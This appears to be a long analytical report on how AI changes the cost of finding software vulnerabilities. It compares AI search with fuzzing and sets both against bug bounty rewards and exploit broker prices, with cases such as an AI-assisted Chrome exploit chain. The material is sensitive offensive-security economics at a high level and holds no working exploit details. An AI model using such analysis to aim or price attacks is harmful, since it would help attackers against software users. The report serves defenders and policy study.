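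These figures exclude the cost of paying people to write harnesses and fix bugs. According to Black Hat's *ClusterFuzz Fuzzing At Google Scale* (2019), slides from a talk by Google's fuzzing team, ClusterFuzz automates nearly everything else, including removing duplicates. A crash confirms that a bug is real, so validation adds much less to the cost of fuzzing than to that of AI search.

Claude Mythos Preview's search of OpenBSD cost at most $833 per finding before human checking. AI therefore looks several times cheaper than fuzzing, even on code that others had already examined heavily. However, the AI figure comes from a new method's first pass over one system, while the fuzzing figure comes from the seventh to ninth years of an effort covering hundreds of projects.

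#### The same flaws, with and without AI

The AIxCC contest allows a fairer comparison, because Zhang and colleagues also ran an ordinary fuzzer, without AI, on the contest's planted flaws. It found 34 of the 63 flaws in 8,906 hours of processor time. At one cent an hour, that is $89, or $2.60 per flaw found. The researchers made the job easier by fuzzing only the harnesses that could reach a planted flaw. Fuzzing every harness in every challenge for as long would have taken at most about 225,000 hours, which raises the cost to $66 per flaw. The lowest cost among the contest's AI systems was $935 per flaw.

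The fuzzer found 30 of the 40 flaws in programs written in C, many of which the organisers had deliberately made easy to find by fuzzing, but only four of the 23 in Java. The AI systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed. Fuzzing was far cheaper than AI for the flaws it found, but nobody knows whether it could have found the others, or at what cost.

AI search is also expensive compared with other conventional tools. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) reports that RepoAudit, an AI research system that searches whole projects, cost an average of $173 per project. At one cent per core-hour, $173 would pay for about two years of fuzzing on one core. General coding agents were also costly, at $1.77 per warning for Claude Code and $2.93 for Codex, and these warnings may not be real vulnerabilities.

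### Does AI search follow the same law?

Nobody seems to have published a curve showing how confirmed findings increase with spending when AI searches real code. AISI's tests on practice tasks suggest the curve would resemble fuzzing's, since each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same amount.

Anthropic's CyberGym results also suggest that marginal costs rise. With a single attempt per program, a success cost at most $40. The next 29 attempts cost about $43 more per program and succeeded on another 28 percent of programs, or roughly $154 per additional success, nearly four times as much. However, two data points can't establish the shape of the cost curve, and the two tests had different spending limits.

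AI search will probably behave differently at first. Böhme and Falk's law covers fuzzers that choose inputs at random and therefore keep triggering the same bugs. A scaffold can send each agent to a different file. The cost per finding may stay fairly steady while unsearched files remain, and should start to rise when agents return to code they have already read. A searcher who will accept a flaw in any program can also delay the rise by moving to another program, as the researchers who searched WordPress plugins did.

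A campaign's results can show how far the marginal cost has risen. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* explains a method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking German naval codes. It estimates the chance that the next attempt finds something new by dividing the number of things found exactly once by the number of attempts.

Suppose 1,000 AI runs at $20 each find 40 distinct flaws, ten of them found by only one run each. The average cost is $500 per flaw. Ten flaws found once in 1,000 runs imply that the next run has about a 1 percent chance of finding a new flaw, so the next flaw should cost about $2,000. In general, the marginal cost is the average cost multiplied by the number of distinct flaws and divided by the number found only once. This estimate works best when the runs are interchangeable, which is less true if each starts from a different file. Reporting how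 many runs found each flaw would make this calculation possible, but evaluators usually discard duplicates without doing so.

Public records show no sign yet that the supply of bugs is running out. In *Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research* (2026), Lbath, Suri and colleagues studied severe bugs that had been in programs for at least ten years. From July to October 2026, people reported such bugs 6 to 11 times as often as in 2025. Most records about the Linux kernel include the bug's age, but only 2 to 3 percent of the rest do. Nobody knows how much more searchers spent in 2026, so we can't tell from the records whether each old bug became cheaper or more expensive to find. The rise could come from better tools, much more searching or both.

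### Why a new model can restart the curve

Böhme and Falk varied the number of machines but kept the fuzzer the same. A better AI model changes the chance of finding each bug, so bugs that were practically out of reach can become easy to find. Microsoft Research saw the same effect with new fuzzers. After a team has run a sophisticated fuzzer until it finds almost nothing, a new one written in five lines of Python can find many more good bugs. Microsoft Research therefore concludes that the chance of finding a bug depends more on the fuzzer than on the product, and that running twelve different fuzzers for a month should work better than running one for a year.

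Suppose a flaw lies behind a check for a specific eight-byte value. A fuzzer that guesses at random has a 1 in 2⁶⁴ chance of passing the check with each input. At 1,000 inputs a second and one cent an hour, passing it would cost about $50 billion on average. A model that reads the check may write the right value on its first attempt, for a few cents. Some fuzzers can copy such values from the program, but they have more trouble when the program first decodes or decompresses the input.

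Zhang and colleagues found that the AI systems in the contest could build inputs that matched complicated text patterns or still triggered the flaw after decompression. In 15 of the 22 cases where AI beat the fuzzer, the systems also had a recent code change to guide their search. But none of the systems found either of two curl flaws that required exact cryptographic calculations, which the models kept getting wrong.

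More fuzzing may do little to uncover the kind of bugs that AI found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. In Schneier on Security's *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*, a reader quotes the original article as saying the code had already been "fuzzed for millions of CPU-hours". At one cent an hour, a million hours costs $10,000, so the flaws probably survived because those fuzzers were very unlikely to trigger them, rather than because more fuzzing was unaffordable. Similarly, fuzzing had found about 16,000 bugs in Chrome by 2020, yet Security Affairs' *Google AI Supercharges Chrome Security, Fixing 1,072 Bugs* describes many more that AI-assisted work found in 2026.

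This makes a flattening curve hard to interpret. Imagine a program with 100 bugs that one input in a thousand triggers and another 100 that one input in ten million triggers. After 10,000 inputs, a fuzzer has found practically all of the first group and probably none of the second. The program then appears to have no bugs left, although half of them remain. Microsoft Research argues that no method of extrapolation can avoid this problem, because the hidden group doesn't affect the early results. Böhme and Falk saw something similar when they fuzzed libxml2, a library for reading structured text, for three months. Growth in coverage followed one straight line on the logarithmic scale, then unexpectedly switched to another.

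The marginal cost of finding a vulnerability may drop sharply with each new model, then rise again as searchers use up the ones that model finds easily. A campaign run just after a release may therefore look cheap, and repeating it a year later with the same model on the same code would probably cost more per finding.

### Why searchers use both

In late 2024, Google researchers using AI to look for vulnerabilities still expected fuzzing to be at least as effective overall, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google OSS-Fuzz Harnesses AI to Expose 26 Hidden Security Vulnerabilities*. They hoped AI would catch what fuzzing missed. Two years later, fuzzing still seems better value for finding crashes that simple inputs can trigger, but the results from OpenSSL and Chrome suggest that AI now has the advantage in code that fuzzers have already covered thoroughly.

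A defender should therefore spend the next dollar on whichever method has the lower marginal cost. In the earlier example, if an AI system found validated bugs for $1,000 each, the defender should fuzz until the fuzzer finds the fifth bug, which costs $800, and then switch to AI, because the sixth would cost $1,600 with the fuzzer.

Each method can also make the other cheaper. A fuzzer reaches only the code that its harnesses lead to, and writing harnesses takes skill. SC Media reported in 2024 that AI-written harnesses had let OSS-Fuzz reach 370,000 more lines of code in 272 projects and find 26 bugs that Google said it could not have found otherwise. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) reports that this work also found new vulnerabilities in OpenSSL.

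Five of the seven AIxCC finalists combined fuzzing with AI agents that directly wrote inputs meant to cause a crash. When an agent's input failed, the fuzzer could use it as a starting point and try thousands of variations. In some systems, the fuzzer also gave agents inputs that reached suspicious code without triggering the flaw, and the agents then tried to trigger it. The team 42-b3yond-6ug, which built its system around fuzzing and used AI mainly to supply starting inputs, spent almost the same per flaw as Theori, which built its system around AI agents.

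The cost of AI is harder to isolate when a search combines AI with fuzzing. Less than a quarter of the contest's bill was for models, and the rest was for computers, which ran the fuzzers and the other tools. An evaluator tracking the cost of AI search should report the two amounts separately, because cheaper tokens reduce only the spending on models.

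## How does AI's cost compare with bug bounty prices?

DARPA compared its cost of $152 per task with bug bounties, but a bounty is a price. It is the amount a software owner will pay for a report, whether the finder spent an hour or six months on it. Pesoli and colleagues point out that a price also depends on how useful the result is to the buyer, how scarce it is and whether the buyer could get it another way.

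### What do owners pay?

Google paid a record $17.1 million to 747 researchers in 2025, according to TechRadar, or about $22,900 each. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* gives totals for four live hacking events, where researchers filed about 384 reports and earned $2.9 million, or roughly $7,700 per report. The averages ranged from $4,900 in Las Vegas to $12,300 at an event on cloud services. Some reports presumably earned nothing, so the average accepted report earned more. But Google invites researchers to these events, and an ordinary report from someone it didn't invite probably earns less.

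Individual rewards vary far more than these averages. Since October 2026, the base reward for a memory-handling flaw in Chrome has been $2,000, while a full exploit chain can earn $250,000. SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* reports that Google offers up to $1.5 million for a lasting takeover of the security chip in its Pixel phones that needs no action by the owner.

In the AI searches with published costs, running the model cost between $0.64 and $2,283 per result, well below $7,700. However, the cheapest results came from small Node.js packages and WordPress plugins, whose maintainers often can't pay rewards.

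### What does an unclaimed reward show?

An unclaimed bounty may be better evidence of cost than a claimed one. In *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, Schechter (2002) proposed measuring a system's security by its "cost to break", the lowest expected cost at which anyone could find and exploit a vulnerability in it. To measure this, the system's owner offers a fixed reward for every new vulnerability, fixes each one, and waits until the reports stop. Anyone who could find another for less than the reward would profit by reporting it, so if a $10,000 reward goes unclaimed, the next vulnerability should cost at least $10,000 to find.

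A paid reward sets an upper limit on the cost of obtaining a flaw, because a criminal could have bought the same flaw at that price. Schechter also suggested raising the reward over time until somebody claims it. A finder can't wait long for a higher reward, because a rival might report the flaw first. The reward paid should therefore be close to the cost of finding the flaw. A public record of these rewards would be a good way to track the cost of discovery as AI improves.

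The argument assumes, first, that finders can count on being paid. Suppose a vulnerability costs *c* dollars to find, the reward is *R*, and the owner accepts and pays for a finding with probability *a*. Searching is profitable on average only if *c* is less than *a* × *R*. If half of all good findings earn nothing because someone else reported them first, an unclaimed $10,000 reward shows only that the cost is above $5,000. Searchers who can't afford a run of failures will want a wider margin.

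Schechter also assumes that enough capable people are looking. Before AI, a reward could go unclaimed because the few experts who might have earned it were busy. Now many more people can search, so an unclaimed reward should be better evidence that the remaining flaws are expensive to find. But the searchers may all be using the same few models. Kara Sprague, the head of the bounty platform HackerOne, warns that these models share blind spots, and that running one a hundred times gives "variations of one kind". So a thousand failed searches with one model are much weaker evidence than a thousand by people using different methods.

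The finder must also prefer the owner's reward to what they could gain elsewhere. *Bug Auctions* (Ozment, 2004) named two exceptions to Schechter's proposal: people who would gain more by using the flaw themselves, and flaws that sell for more than the reward on the black market. Schechter answered that anyone who secretly buys or sells a flaw will be tempted to report it and collect the reward too. This works for small sums, but one broker has offered up to $3 million for a way into Chrome, twelve times Google's top reward, and reporting the flaws would destroy what the broker paid for. If nobody claimed Google's $250,000, that might be because finders were selling elsewhere.

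Schechter's lower limit holds only while the owner has fixed every known flaw, because someone who learns of an unfixed flaw doesn't have to search for one. That condition has become much harder to meet. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ уничтожил Bug Bounty. Даже Intel перестала платить за найденные уязвимости*, reports that the backlog of confirmed but unfixed vulnerabilities on HackerOne grew more than 21-fold in the year to March 2026.

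Even without these problems, the cost to break one copy of a program is a poor measure of how much the program can safely protect, because an attacker can reuse the same exploit. An exploit for a popular browser works on millions of machines. Schechter gives the example of a system that costs $1,000 to break and protects $100. He notes that a thief would leave it alone only if the same break can't be used for ten or more thefts.

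### When is a report worth sending?

The condition *c* < *a* × *R* also predicts when reports will flood in. As AI lowers *c*, senders can make money with a lower chance of acceptance. They don't pay for the review, so the owner's costs don't affect their decision to submit.

Suppose two senders submit vulnerability reports to a software owner. The first has a model write reports for $20 each and forwards them unchecked, and the owner accepts 2 percent. The second spends $600 on each report, mostly for labor, and the owner accepts 90 percent. Reviewing any report takes half an hour and costs the owner $75.

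| | Unchecked reports | Careful reports |
|---|---|---|
| Sender's cost per report | $20 | $600 |
| Chance of acceptance | 2% | 90% |
| Sender's average profit, $2,000 reward | $20 | $1,200 |
| Sender's average profit, $500 reward | −$10 | −$150 |
| Sender's average profit, $2,000 reward and $75 fee | −$55 | $1,125 |
| Owner's review cost per accepted report | $3,750 | $83 |

With a $2,000 reward, both senders make money. The owner reads 50 unchecked reports to get one real finding, which costs the owner $5,750 including the reward. The sender spent $1,000 to produce it. If the model's price fell to $2 per report, the first sender could break even with one acceptance in a thousand. At that rate, the owner would spend $75,000 on reviews for each real finding.

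Cutting the reward to $500 stops both unchecked and careful reports. Charging senders for the review works better in this example, since the careful sender still earns $1,125. According to Ozment, Schechter had suggested such a fee and also wanted every report to include a program that exploits the flaw. However, beginners may be unable or unwilling to risk the fee. Requiring a working exploit adds little work for a careful sender and forces a careless one to do some of the checking.

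When bounties are high, a very low acceptance rate can be enough to break even. SEC-bench's *OpenAI Codex (v0.115.0) + GPT-5.4 (xhigh)*, a page from a benchmark of security tasks, lists seven bugs in Chrome's JavaScript engine that the model failed to solve, each with what appears to be its original bounty, $7,000. The attempts cost $6 to $29 each, with an average of $14. At that average, one bounty would cover the model costs of 500 attempts. Seven failures are too few to rule out a success rate of one in 500, or even one in five.

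### How owners changed their rewards in 2026

Owners took nearly every measure in the example except the fee. In the spring, Google cut Chrome's base reward for memory-handling flaws to $500, and researchers told SecurityWeek that some rewards were now a tenth of what they had been. Google also asked for short reports with little more than a way to reproduce the bug, because AI had made long write-ups effortless and Google's own tools could explain bugs. For flaws in parts of the Linux kernel that Google doesn't maintain, it wanted concrete proof that an attacker could exploit them on its devices.

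In May, GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, told researchers that one validated finding was worth more than ten speculative ones. The queue of reports kept growing. In July, GitHub (2026) announced a permanent invitation-only programme for researchers with a good record, with higher pay and faster answers. The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026) reports that payments to everyone else fell by at least half at every level of severity.

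In mid-September, Intel stopped paying for reports altogether, though it still accepts them and offers public credit in return. Antipov notes that Intel gave no reason, so it is unclear how much AI influenced the decision. Two weeks later, Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws through its bounty programme for the open-source software it publishes, such as the programming language Go. Google still accepts reports about the supply chain behind that software and plans an update in early 2027 (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*).

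The Internet Bug Bounty, which HackerOne runs for widely shared open-source software, stopped taking reports in the spring and then returned with much lower rewards. The table shows the main changes:

| Programme | Old reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Internet Bug Bounty, critical flaw | $9,250 | $2,257 |
| Internet Bug Bounty, medium flaw | $1,843 | $297 |
| GitHub, critical flaw | $20,000 to over $30,000 | $10,000, or at least $30,000 for invited researchers |
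| Intel, all products | $500 to $100,000 | None |
| Google's open-source software, product flaws | $100 to $31,337 | No new reports accepted |
| Chrome, base reward for memory-handling flaws | $500 (since spring) | $2,000 (since October) |
| Android and Google devices, top reward | $1 million | $1.5 million |

Rewards mostly fell for the flaws that AI finds easily and held steady or rose for the hardest work. The Internet Bug Bounty cut its rewards by 84 percent for medium-severity flaws and 76 percent for critical ones. When Google raised its top Android reward, it said it was prioritizing the kinds of flaws that AI tools have more trouble finding.

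Chrome's rewards fell and then partly recovered within about six months. Gangwar (2026), in *Google will pay you up to $20,000 for Chrome security bugs*, reports that Google quadrupled the base reward, brought back a $2,000 bonus for new fuzzers, and added rewards for medium-severity flaws unrelated to memory. The cost of finding bugs in Chrome surely didn't quadruple over the summer; Google changed what it wanted to buy. Bounty prices are therefore a poor way to track the cost of discovery from month to month.

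Intel's experience shows another limit of Schechter's argument. By 29 September, about two weeks after Intel stopped paying for reports, its new programme listed 25, though the count doesn't show how many were valid. The people who sent them had some reason other than pay, perhaps recognition or practice. If people keep sending reports when the reward is zero, the reward can't be what drives their search.

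### Worthless reports and cheap valid ones

If reports surge and most are false, AI has made it cheaper to write a convincing report, which wastes reviewers' time but does not show whether real flaws have become cheaper to find. If most are valid, finding flaws has probably become cheaper, or many more people are searching.

Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, quotes Google's explanation that the "vast majority" of the automated reports to its open-source programme were not valid. Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, writes that Google had already complained in March about both invented bugs and low-impact ones, which are real but which a maintainer may not think worth the time to fix.

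HackerOne's numbers are evidence of the second problem. Antipov reports that the number of reports rose 76 percent in the year to March 2026 while the useful share stayed roughly the same, so the number of useful ones must also have risen by about 76 percent. The curl project received 87 reports by April, a pace of about 325 a year, and Antipov says that AI agents were finding real errors in curl as well as raising false alarms.

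Some of the best AI findings now reach software owners outside the bounty system. Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026), the release notes for Chrome 156, covers 353 security fixes, including six for critical flaws, and lists no award for any of the six. Google found one itself, and OpenAI's security tool found another. Xinyang Ge reported the other four, and one of those entries lists Ge's affiliation as Anthropic and credits help from Claude. An owner who gets critical findings for free has less reason to pay a bounty hunter $10,000 for the next one, even if the bounty hunter's costs haven't changed.

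Requiring a working proof or a fee with each report filters out false reports, but does nothing about valid ones that arrive faster than anyone can fix them. Lower rewards reduce both kinds, but some finders may then stop looking or sell what they find to someone else.

#### HackerOne's contrary view

In *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable* (Sprague, 2026), HackerOne's chief executive argues that if AI were pushing researchers aside, their pay would be falling. Instead, researchers earned more than $47 million through the platform in the first half of 2026, over 25 percent more than a year earlier. She accepts that easy findings now pay less, and says the people pulling ahead do work that models can't.

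HackerOne earns money by connecting companies with these researchers, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The figure is also a total, which can rise while the price of each finding falls. If useful reports rose 76 percent and payments 25 percent, the average payment per useful report fell by about 29 percent. This estimate is rough because the two figures cover different periods and some programmes on the platform may pay nothing. Google similarly expected its total payments to rise in 2026 despite paying less for many individual bugs.

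The $47 million earned on HackerOne also may not all have gone to people working by hand. NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* describes how a system made by the security company XBOW reached first place on the platform's US leaderboard, with 285 vulnerabilities. If part of the money went to companies like XBOW, or to researchers who let a model do most of the searching, the increase is weak evidence of demand for human ingenuity. Sprague's claim that difficult work still commands high prices has better support, since the higher Android rewards and GitHub's invited tier both suggest it.

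### Six days' work for $250,000

XBOW has since earned one of the highest rewards for a browser. In August 2026, it built an exploit chain for Chrome on Windows that could run a program on the computer as soon as someone opened a web page. The chain combined three flaws, in Chrome's JavaScript engine, its decoder for animated images and its crash handler (Dolan-Gavitt, 2026, *Zero to Calc in Six Days*). Google paid $250,000, the first award of that size under rules introduced in April.

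XBOW split the work into parallel campaigns for a broad search, for each layer of Chrome's protection and for joining the parts into one exploit. Agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol searched the source code, tested ideas and developed the separate stages. People chose the targets, challenged the agents' results, redirected searches and decided which parts to combine.

Dolan-Gavitt calculated from the usage logs that the model cost roughly $40,000 over the six days. That total covers the whole campaign, so it should include failed searches and the backup exploits that XBOW prepared for each stage. XBOW needed those backups. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model* (2026) reports that Google already knew about one of the bugs in an earlier version of the chain, so XBOW had to replace it. The total is about twenty times the cost of earlier AI exploits that targeted only a browser's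 JavaScript engine.

XBOW did not publish the cost of human labor. The Hacker News reports that one researcher, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, built the chain with the agents. If he worked twelve hours a day at $150 an hour, his time cost $10,800 and the whole chain cost about $51,000, a fifth of the reward. At $500 an hour, which may be closer to the going rate for such an expert, the total would be $76,000. Dolan-Gavitt's account mentions "researchers," so others may have worked on it too.

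At $51,000 per attempt, a campaign like this breaks even if one in five attempts succeeds. Nobody knows the real success rate, because XBOW had prepared for months. It set itself the challenge in January, and its first Chrome chain took two months. At the six-day sprint's daily rate for model use, those two months would have added about $400,000, far more than the reward. The earlier work was less intensive and probably cost less per day, but its cost is unknown, so the $40,000 is only the cost of a repeat by a team that had already learned how to do it.

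Still, the fall in cost is large even on cautious assumptions. Dolan-Gavitt estimates that before language models, a Chrome chain took four people six to nine months. At $150 an hour, that is between $580,000 and $860,000 in wages, so a team paid at that rate would have lost money on a $250,000 reward. XBOW's chain cost perhaps a tenth as much. Dolan-Gavitt's company sells AI testing and benefits if the drop looks large, but even if his estimate is twice the true effort, the new chain was several times cheaper.

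Another AI-assisted chain took longer and earned less than XBOW's. *Journey to Root, Episode I* describes how the security company Calif chained five Chrome vulnerabilities in three months of part-time work, most of it done using Gemini, Claude and Codex. The chain led from the JavaScript engine into the process that handles graphics, and Google paid $117,000 in total. Calif does not say how much the models cost. It had a reliable exploit in early June, two months before XBOW's sprint. Better models could therefore explain part of the difference in speed, as could XBOW's larger agent budget or full-time work.

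By Schechter's reasoning, a reward worth five times the cost should attract many more claims. But Google grants at most four awards of $250,000 a year, according to Jornal 24 Horas' *Pesquisadores usam IA para encontrar falhas no Google Chrome* (2026). Once Google has paid all four, the lack of a fifth claim will not be evidence of what a chain costs.

Expertise is also a barrier. Dolan-Gavitt is an associate professor at New York University and a researcher at XBOW, and he knew which of the agents' ideas to pursue. Someone with $40,000 and the same model, but without his experience, might have spent the money over the six days without getting a chain.

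## What do exploit broker prices say about the cost of discovery?

XBOW's six-day project to produce a Chrome exploit chain probably cost less than $100,000, and Google paid $250,000 for the chain. Crowdfense, an exploit broker in the United Arab Emirates, advertises $1.5 million for a full chain against Chrome on a desktop computer and up to $3 million for one against Chrome on a phone. These offers are probably far above the cost of the work, so they don't show that a chain still takes more than a million dollars to develop.

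### What the buyer gets

Brokers sell more than the bug itself. The news site ForkLog says demand centres on a "window of opportunity", a guaranteed period of undetected access. Brokers therefore develop the exploits they buy into finished products before reselling them.

According to Pesoli and colleagues, the highest prices go to exploit chains that work remotely, need no click from the victim ("zero-click"), escape the sandbox and stay on the device. The chain also has to run on the right versions, rarely fail and be hard to detect. An update can break it at any time, so someone has to maintain it.

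Payment terms reflect the risk that a flaw will be fixed after the sale. Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company whose emails leaked in 2015, agreed to pay $45,000 for an Adobe Flash exploit, half at once and the rest in two monthly instalments. The instalments presumably let the buyer stop paying if Adobe fixed the flaw in the meantime. The example comes from *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), a collection of about 150 prices that AI research agents helped compile from court files, leaks and press reports.

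### Twelve years of rising offers

The table combines prices from that compilation with a survey of public price lists in TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege*. The 2012 figures are a magazine's estimates, and the rest are the most that a broker said it would pay:

| Year | Source of the price | iPhone chain | Android chain | Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Forbes | $100,000–$250,000 | $30,000–$60,000 | $80,000–$200,000 |
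| 2015 | Zerodium | $500,000 | $100,000 | $80,000 |
| 2019 | Zerodium | $2 million | $2.5 million | $500,000 |
| 2019 | Crowdfense | $3 million | $3 million | $1.5 million (Windows) |
| 2024 | Crowdfense | $5–7 million | $5 million | $1.5 million (desktop), $2–3 million (phone) |

Crowdfense's highest offer in 2024 was $9 million, for a zero-click exploit chain that arrives by text message. Offers were far lower for exploits against network devices, at $100,000 for a Cisco or Fortinet firewall and $50,000 for a home router.

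The best-known public exploit prices are older than every AI model that has built a browser exploit chain. TrendAI was still using Crowdfense's 2024 price list in early 2026. Zerodium, the first broker to publish a full price chart, appears to have closed in early 2025, according to SecurityWeek.

### What have buyers actually paid?

An advertised maximum costs a broker nothing and attracts attention. The compilation puts actual payments at 30 to 70 percent of the advertised maximum, citing academic work from 2022. Few payments have become public, and most of those did so through a leak, a trial or a seller who chose to talk:

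| Year | What the buyer got | Buyer | Paid | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Linux kernel zero-day | US government agency | $50,000 | Seller's published account |
| 2012 | iPhone exploit | US government contractor | $250,000 | Forbes |
| 2014 | Windows exploit, exclusive | Hacking Team | $95,000 | Leaked emails |
| 2016 | Way into one locked iPhone | FBI | $900,000 | Washington Post |
| Up to 2025 | Eight stolen exploits | Operation Zero | $1.3 million in total | US court case |

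The last case is the most recent and the easiest to misread. Peter Williams, a manager at a US defence contractor, stole eight exploits from his employer and sold them to Operation Zero, a Russian broker, for about $162,000 each. Operation Zero had advertised up to $20 million for a phone exploit chain, and the compilation treats the 124-fold gap between these prices as the most important number in the market.

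That comparison is weak. The $20 million was for a complete zero-click chain against a current phone, and the $162,000 is an average over eight exploits that may have been much simpler. Williams had also stolen the exploits he sold, so he could profit at any price. His employer had paid for their discovery, and we can't infer that cost from his sale price.

In 2016, however, the FBI paid $900,000 to get into an old iPhone it already had. Zerodium had offered $500,000, and briefly $1 million, for an exploit chain that could take over an iPhone remotely, which is harder. The FBI badly wanted what was on that phone, and this may explain the price better than the difficulty of the work does.

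### Why the price is not the cost

Pesoli and colleagues list usefulness, scarcity, substitutes, exclusivity and legal risk among the factors that set an exploit's price. Production cost is not on their list, though it limits how many exploits reach the market. Ellis (2026) goes further in *What Is a Bug Worth?* and argues that a vulnerability has no intrinsic price, only an expected payoff from using it.

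A 2007 sale of a Linux flaw shows that the price of an exploit can vary widely between buyers even when the cost of finding the flaw is the same. One US agency offered the researcher Charlie Miller $10,000, which he declined. Another offered $80,000 if the exploit worked on a particular version of Linux, then paid $50,000 without that condition.

Sellers charge extra for exclusivity. In 2024, a seller on an underground forum offered an exploit against Fortinet's remote-access software for about $30,000, or $60,000 to be the only buyer.

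Legal risk can raise a price or remove a buyer altogether. On 24 February 2026, the US government sanctioned Operation Zero under a law against trade-secret theft that it had never before applied to an exploit broker, according to Rescana's *US Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero* (2026). Williams was sentenced to more than seven years in prison. Anyone still willing to supply such a buyer will want more money for the same work.

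ForkLog notes that agencies regard spying tools as cheaper and safer than recruiting human agents. What an agency will pay for a phone exploit chain therefore depends partly on what a human agent would cost, however little the chain cost to build.

Contest prizes suggest how far price and cost can diverge. China's Tianfu Cup paid $200,000 for an iPhone exploit chain in 2018 and $180,000 for another in 2020, when Zerodium was advertising $1.5 million and $2 million respectively. The contest chains may not have met a broker's standards. But the Chinese government had also barred researchers from Pwn2Own, the main foreign contest, so they had fewer options and more reason to accept a lower price.

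TrendAI, which runs Pwn2Own, calculates that Crowdfense offers 20 to 40 times the contest prize for a phone exploit chain but only 2 to 5 times the prize for a home router exploit. However, by TrendAI's own figures, the router multiple is as high as 17 for the smallest prizes. TrendAI concludes that router and firewall exploits are cheap for the access they give, which makes them attractive to governments. Its bug-buying programme competes with the brokers for researchers, which could bias its analysis, but the price gap can be checked against the lists.

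#### A ceiling on spending

An exploit's price limits what a profit-seeking producer will spend to develop it. Suppose a team wants to sell Crowdfense an exploit chain for desktop Chrome, advertised at $1.5 million. The team expects to receive half that amount and has an 80 percent chance of selling before Google fixes one of the flaws, so a finished chain brings in $600,000 on average. If only one project in three produces a chain, the team loses money on average when it spends more than $200,000 per project, but the actual cost could be anywhere below that.

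Exploit prices can stay well above the cost of discovery because it is hard for new sellers to enter the market and push prices down. Few people have the skill, and buyers prefer sellers they already trust because they cannot inspect an exploit before paying for it. Secrecy also hides the profits that might attract competitors.

A broker's price can be so far above the cost of discovery that it is almost useless as an upper limit. Crowdfense lists $500,000 for an exploit that takes over a WordPress site remotely. Searchlight Cyber's researcher found an exploit chain of that kind with about $25 of computing. Even a hundred such searches would cost about $2,500, or 0.5% of the advertised price.

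### Do rising prices show that discovery is still hard?

Vlcek, of the security company AISLE, draws the opposite conclusion from the same price lists in *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*. He writes that top prices rose from $1.5 million in 2016 to $2.5 million in 2019 and $7 to $9 million today. He argues that if AI had turned discovery into a commodity, the new supply should have pushed prices down.

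Vlcek accepts that shallow bugs and exploits for published flaws have become cheap. He explains the rest by arguing that everyone who asks the same public model gets much the same answers. A flaw that any user can find is therefore worth almost nothing to a buyer who wants exclusive access, while one that only a single searcher can find becomes more valuable. With each improvement in tools, searchers use up some of the hard flaws and become able to find still harder ones.

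The first problem with this argument is that its prices stop in 2024, so they can't reflect what AI did in 2026. Its figures for "today" come from Crowdfense's 2024 list, which predates Claude Mythos Preview and XBOW's chain by two years. Vlcek also describes brokers as paying these sums, but they are advertised maximums.

The series also switches from Zerodium to Crowdfense, which makes the increase look steeper. Crowdfense's own price for an iPhone chain rose from $3 million in 2019 to between $5 million and $7 million in 2024, or 11 to 18 percent a year. The steep rise is mostly in prices for phone exploits. Crowdfense's top offer for Chrome on a desktop was $1.5 million in both years, a fall after inflation, though the two lists may not define the product identically. Its 2024 price for a zero-click takeover of Windows was $1 million, the same as Zerodium's last published price.

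Phones were also getting harder to attack. Pesoli and colleagues cite people in the trade who say prices rose because the work is more complex and takes longer. An iPhone exploit chain in 2024 had to defeat protections that did not exist in 2016, so the two prices are for different products. Tools could have made each step much cheaper, and the total price could still have risen because Apple and Google added more steps.

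Vlcek's own examples are evidence against using a flaw's price to infer how hard it was to find. He lists famous flaws, such as Heartbleed in OpenSSL and the one in the file-transfer program MOVEit, none of which, he says, was technically spectacular. He says they were valuable because of where they were, who could reach them and how few people knew about them. This is a good explanation of their value, and it means that a flaw can be cheap to find and still be worth millions.

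The top of the exploit market is also tiny. Google's *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counts 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025, nearly half in business technology rather than phones or browsers. The public catalogue of vulnerabilities gained 17,223 entries in November 2026 alone. Prices for a few dozen exploit chains a year cannot show how the cost of finding other vulnerabilities has changed.

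AISLE sells vulnerability discovery, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion. In April, AISLE's Stanislav Fort had argued that small, cheap models could find much of what Mythos Preview found. The two claims are compatible if the scarce part is the system around the model, which is what AISLE sells.

### A market in tiers

Pesoli and colleagues predict that unchecked reports will lose value, but they do not expect a general collapse in prices. They expect that software owners will pay a premium for well-documented findings with a tested fix, and that reliable exploit chains will remain a separate product with its own price. Bounty programmes moved roughly in this direction in 2026.

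The prediction also fits the costs at the bottom of the market. *The falling cost of a hack*, by the security company Xint, reports that the model cost of finding one serious flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine fell from $43 in July 2026 to $4.24 in September, but such a flaw is only the first link in an exploit chain. The prediction doesn't settle whether the whole chain has become cheaper to make. Pesoli and colleagues wrote in May, three months before XBOW's sprint. A chain's price can also stay high while the cost of making it falls, which increases the seller's profit.

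#### The half-day

People who sell to governments have begun to divide the exploit market differently. *Introducing the Half-Day* (d'Antoine, 2026), from the small New York security firm Margin Research, defines a half-day as an exploit that is technically a zero-day but targets software that AI models search intensively. The buyer has to assume that someone else will find the flaw soon. The exploit is therefore "halfway to n" before the researcher has discovered it.

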